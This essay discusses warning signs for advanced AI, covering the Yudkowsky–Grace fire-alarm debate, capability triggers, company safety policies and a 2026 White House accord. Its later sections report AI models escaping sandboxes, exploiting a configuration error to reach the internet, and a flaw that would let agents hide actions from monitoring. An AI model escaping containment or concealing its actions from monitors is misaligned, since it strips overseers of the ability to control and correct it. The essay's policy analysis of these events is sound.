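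Researchers' sense of how hard their work is doesn't help much either. Companies pay leading researchers to do things that are barely possible, so their work always feels hard. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that a graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The leading researchers had moved on to harder problems by then and were still struggling.

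Yudkowsky also described a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, sounding less certain than before. One said a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other predicted that scores on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to would not rise from about 50–60% to 80–90%. Within months, a new method had reached about 70% on that test. The prediction had not failed, but Yudkowsky thought people who struggled with a two-year forecast should not be so sure about a much longer one.

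He suggested a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. Suppose everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and that a certain policy was the right response. If that person would then feel perfectly comfortable with the policy, uncertainty about the date was probably not what was stopping them.

Yudkowsky doubted that a stronger sign would change people who had ignored earlier ones. He called this the "law of continued failure" and illustrated it with a country that uses nine-digit numbers as passwords for every bank account. A country that careless will probably not fix the problem after a hundred million passwords leak. He thought that anyone who seriously meant to wait should be able to produce a schedule showing what to start and when, and that people without one were procrastinating.

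Some of his predictions look good nine years later. He expected sceptics in the last years before AGI to point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now converse sensibly and draft research papers, and people still disagree about how close AGI is. His prediction that people would be embarrassed to say AGI was ten years away until the signs were blatant, very near the end, looks weaker. The heads of leading AI companies now publicly give much earlier dates. Either AGI is very near, or people became willing to discuss short timelines before the signs were blatant.

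### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), one of the researchers behind the AI Impacts surveys, agrees that the fear of looking frightened makes people too slow to respond to danger, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with unconcerned actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to go.

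Grace thinks alarms work in several more ordinary ways, none of which requires a single moment when everybody stops being embarrassed. They wake people up. In a school or a dormitory, they signal that someone in authority wants people out. They also give a cautious person something to point to besides their own nervousness.

She believes groups usually respond to danger gradually. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs the air and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Her larger examples follow the same pattern. A few scientists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern led to a safety conference at Asilomar, California, although some colleagues opposed them until the end. People were already investigating the danger to the ozone layer before 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences concluded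 that the evidence of damage was strong and several countries banned the chemicals responsible.

The bombing of Hiroshima is her closest example of an event that forced everyone to take a new danger seriously at once. Even then, the right response was unclear, and Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

These cases are good evidence that people can act without an alarm, but most are dangers that people did respond to. They also left time for discussion. If AI's abilities double every few months, a five-year debate may finish too late. Grace admits that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

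Yudkowsky could be right that no event will settle the matter, even if Grace is also right that people can act before it is settled. Their advice differs most for someone who is not yet convinced. Yudkowsky wants that person to act despite the discomfort, because he thinks it will never go away. Grace tells them to keep judging the evidence and to correct for the pressure to seem calm.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. They make these rules when there is no fire, so nobody can accuse them of panicking. A reader's summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, counts 16 suggestions for overcoming the bias against caution, and building such alarms is only one of them.

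### Deciding in advance

AI companies have tried something similar. A company promises that if tests show its model has a certain dangerous ability, it will add specified protections or stop. People who expect a dangerous model in 2027 and people who expect one in 2060 can both agree to this rule, called a *capability trigger*, because it applies whenever the ability appears.

The ability must be measurable. "When the model becomes dangerous" is useless as a threshold because people would still have to argue about what counts as dangerous, which the rule was supposed to settle. A better threshold is "when the model can break into a well-defended network without help", though testers may still disagree about what counts as well defended. A model might also have the ability but fail the test because the testers did not know how to bring it out.

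The threshold must also leave enough time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that would take a person a year, or 2,000 working hours, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. A precaution that takes a year to prepare has to start three doublings earlier, when AI can do tasks of 250 hours. The table shows where the trigger would have to be for other lead times:

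| Time needed to prepare | Trigger if task length doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 707 hours | 1,414 hours |
| 1 year | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 2 years | 31 hours | 500 hours |
| 5 years | 4 minutes | 63 hours |

If the company tests its models only every four months, it should halve the figures in the middle column, because AI could pass the threshold just after a test.

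At the faster rate, a precaution that takes five years to put in place has to begin when AI can manage only four-minute tasks. AI passed that point years ago, when hardly anyone would have agreed that it was time to start. A trigger can therefore work well for tightening a computer network's security, which may take weeks, but badly for a treaty that takes years to negotiate. Governments would have to start negotiating without waiting for the trigger.

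Finally, the company has to keep its promise even if it has spent billions on the model and its rivals are about to release theirs.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

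This change has a reasonable defence, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But the leading companies could easily be close together when a pause matters most, so the exception would apply exactly when people needed the rule. The change is also uncomfortably like the smoke-filled room, where each person waited to see whether the others would move. A promise that several companies made together, with some way to check on one another, would be more likely to last.

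OpenAI's trigger did go off. In February, it treated a model as "High" for hacking ability under its safety framework for the first time. In August, it said it could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the next level, "Critical", and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

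The warning in this case led to action, but the action was to restrict what most customers could do with the model, and the release went ahead. A trigger may also leave little time to prepare. About seven months passed between the two levels, so any precaution that took longer to prepare would have come too late if work on it had started at "High".

After an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to stay in, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

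During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression program. The company fixed the flaws it had found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

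A company that stops its most valuable work after a warning is responding much better than the students in the smoke. But both pauses came after a model had already escaped, and whatever OpenAI changed in August did not prevent the escape in September. Eleven days is enough time to repair software, but far too little to find out why a model tries to escape if that requires new research.

These warnings also depended on someone noticing what the models were doing. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company also said its own tests had found no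 route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them, which is reassuring only if the monitors work.

### The White House accord

The American government's response was milder. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine powerful models before their release. By late September concern about AI and calls for regulation had grown, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the government as apparently moving towards letting companies regulate themselves.

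On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test or set a level of ability at which a company has to stop.

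Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. If a real superintelligence ever arrives, officials may have trouble announcing it clearly, because agencies would already be using that term for AI in general.

The accord has since become a little more specific. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

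Both sides of the fire-alarm debate could claim this as evidence. Models had broken out of their sandboxes, about as clear a warning as anyone could hope for without a disaster, and the government still did not impose binding rules, as Yudkowsky would predict. But companies that had been free to check their own work have now agreed to outside checks and accepted dates for them, which looks more like the gradual response Grace described. Those dates will mean little unless the auditors can see what they need to and publish what they find. OpenAI's auditor could begin with the repairs that METR and Redwood have not verified.
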